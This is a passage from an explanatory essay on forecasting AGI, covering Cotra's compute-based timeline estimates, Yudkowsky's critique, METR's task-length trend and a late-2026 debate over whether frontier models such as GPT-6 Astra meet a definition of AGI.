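Cotra considered several estimates of the training compute required. The low end was 10^24 operations, the total for a brain performing 10^15 operations per second for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. The high end was about 10^41, her estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. She gave most weight to estimates in between, based on a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power, with its training needs extrapolated from existing networks. She then assumed that price-performance would double every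 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and keep rising. Her median date was about 2050.

The range from 10^24 to 10^41 is 56 doublings, which would take 140 years with a fixed budget and hardware doubling every 2.5 years, but 24 years if training compute grew 5-fold a year. Spending therefore matters even more in Cotra's method than in Moravec's. Her estimate of spending was good, as her figure for 2025 is within about a factor of two of the $490 million for Grok 4. She was too pessimistic about algorithms. If Ho's central estimate is right, they improved about three to four times as fast as she assumed. In 2022 she moved her median forecast to about 2040.

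Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI system use computing power so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought new algorithms would change the requirement before anyone reached it, in ways that a smooth halving time can't represent.

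The record since then partly supports Yudkowsky. GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute of Cotra's lowest estimate and Grok 4 about 500 times, and neither could do everything a person can. But Cotra had given that estimate little weight. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was still useful as a rough upper limit on how long AI would take. This is a reasonable defence, because if training at brain scale would be enough by some date, better algorithms could only bring that date forward. It does assume that the estimate of what is enough isn't too low, which Yudkowsky doubted. His analogy with watts goes too far, though, because scaling experiments show that more training compute makes a network predictably more capable, and more electrical power doesn't do that for a computer.

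Many forecasters have since stopped using the brain as a benchmark and instead measure directly what AI can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it calculated the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model's success rate is 50%. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. For the best model of early 2025, it was about 50 minutes.

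A working month of 167 hours is 200 times longer, or 7.6 doublings. Models would reach it in 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, and in 2027 if each takes four. Moravec and Bostrom made the same calculation, using a starting level, a doubling time and a threshold. This version doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, and it includes gains from better algorithms. But the trend comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score, and a model that fails half the time is of limited use for many jobs. Nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI, either.

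The task-length trend also depends indirectly on hardware. If spending on computing slowed, the doubling time would probably get longer, and no one could predict that change from the measured trend.

### The dispute over AGI in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had reached the top of many tests designed to be hard for it. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says in the announcement that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

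The foundation's own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports the 99.9 percent score for a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the game. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. The foundation did not claim that Astra is AGI.

Progress has also been fast on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

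In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. They included the two newest leaders on its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

This is one organization's judgment about its own work, so it can't settle the matter. But AGI has to cover the whole range of mental tasks, including the daily work of a research institute, and by that definition the case that it has arrived is still weak. The case is much stronger under a narrower definition, such as human-level results on difficult tests with clear answers.
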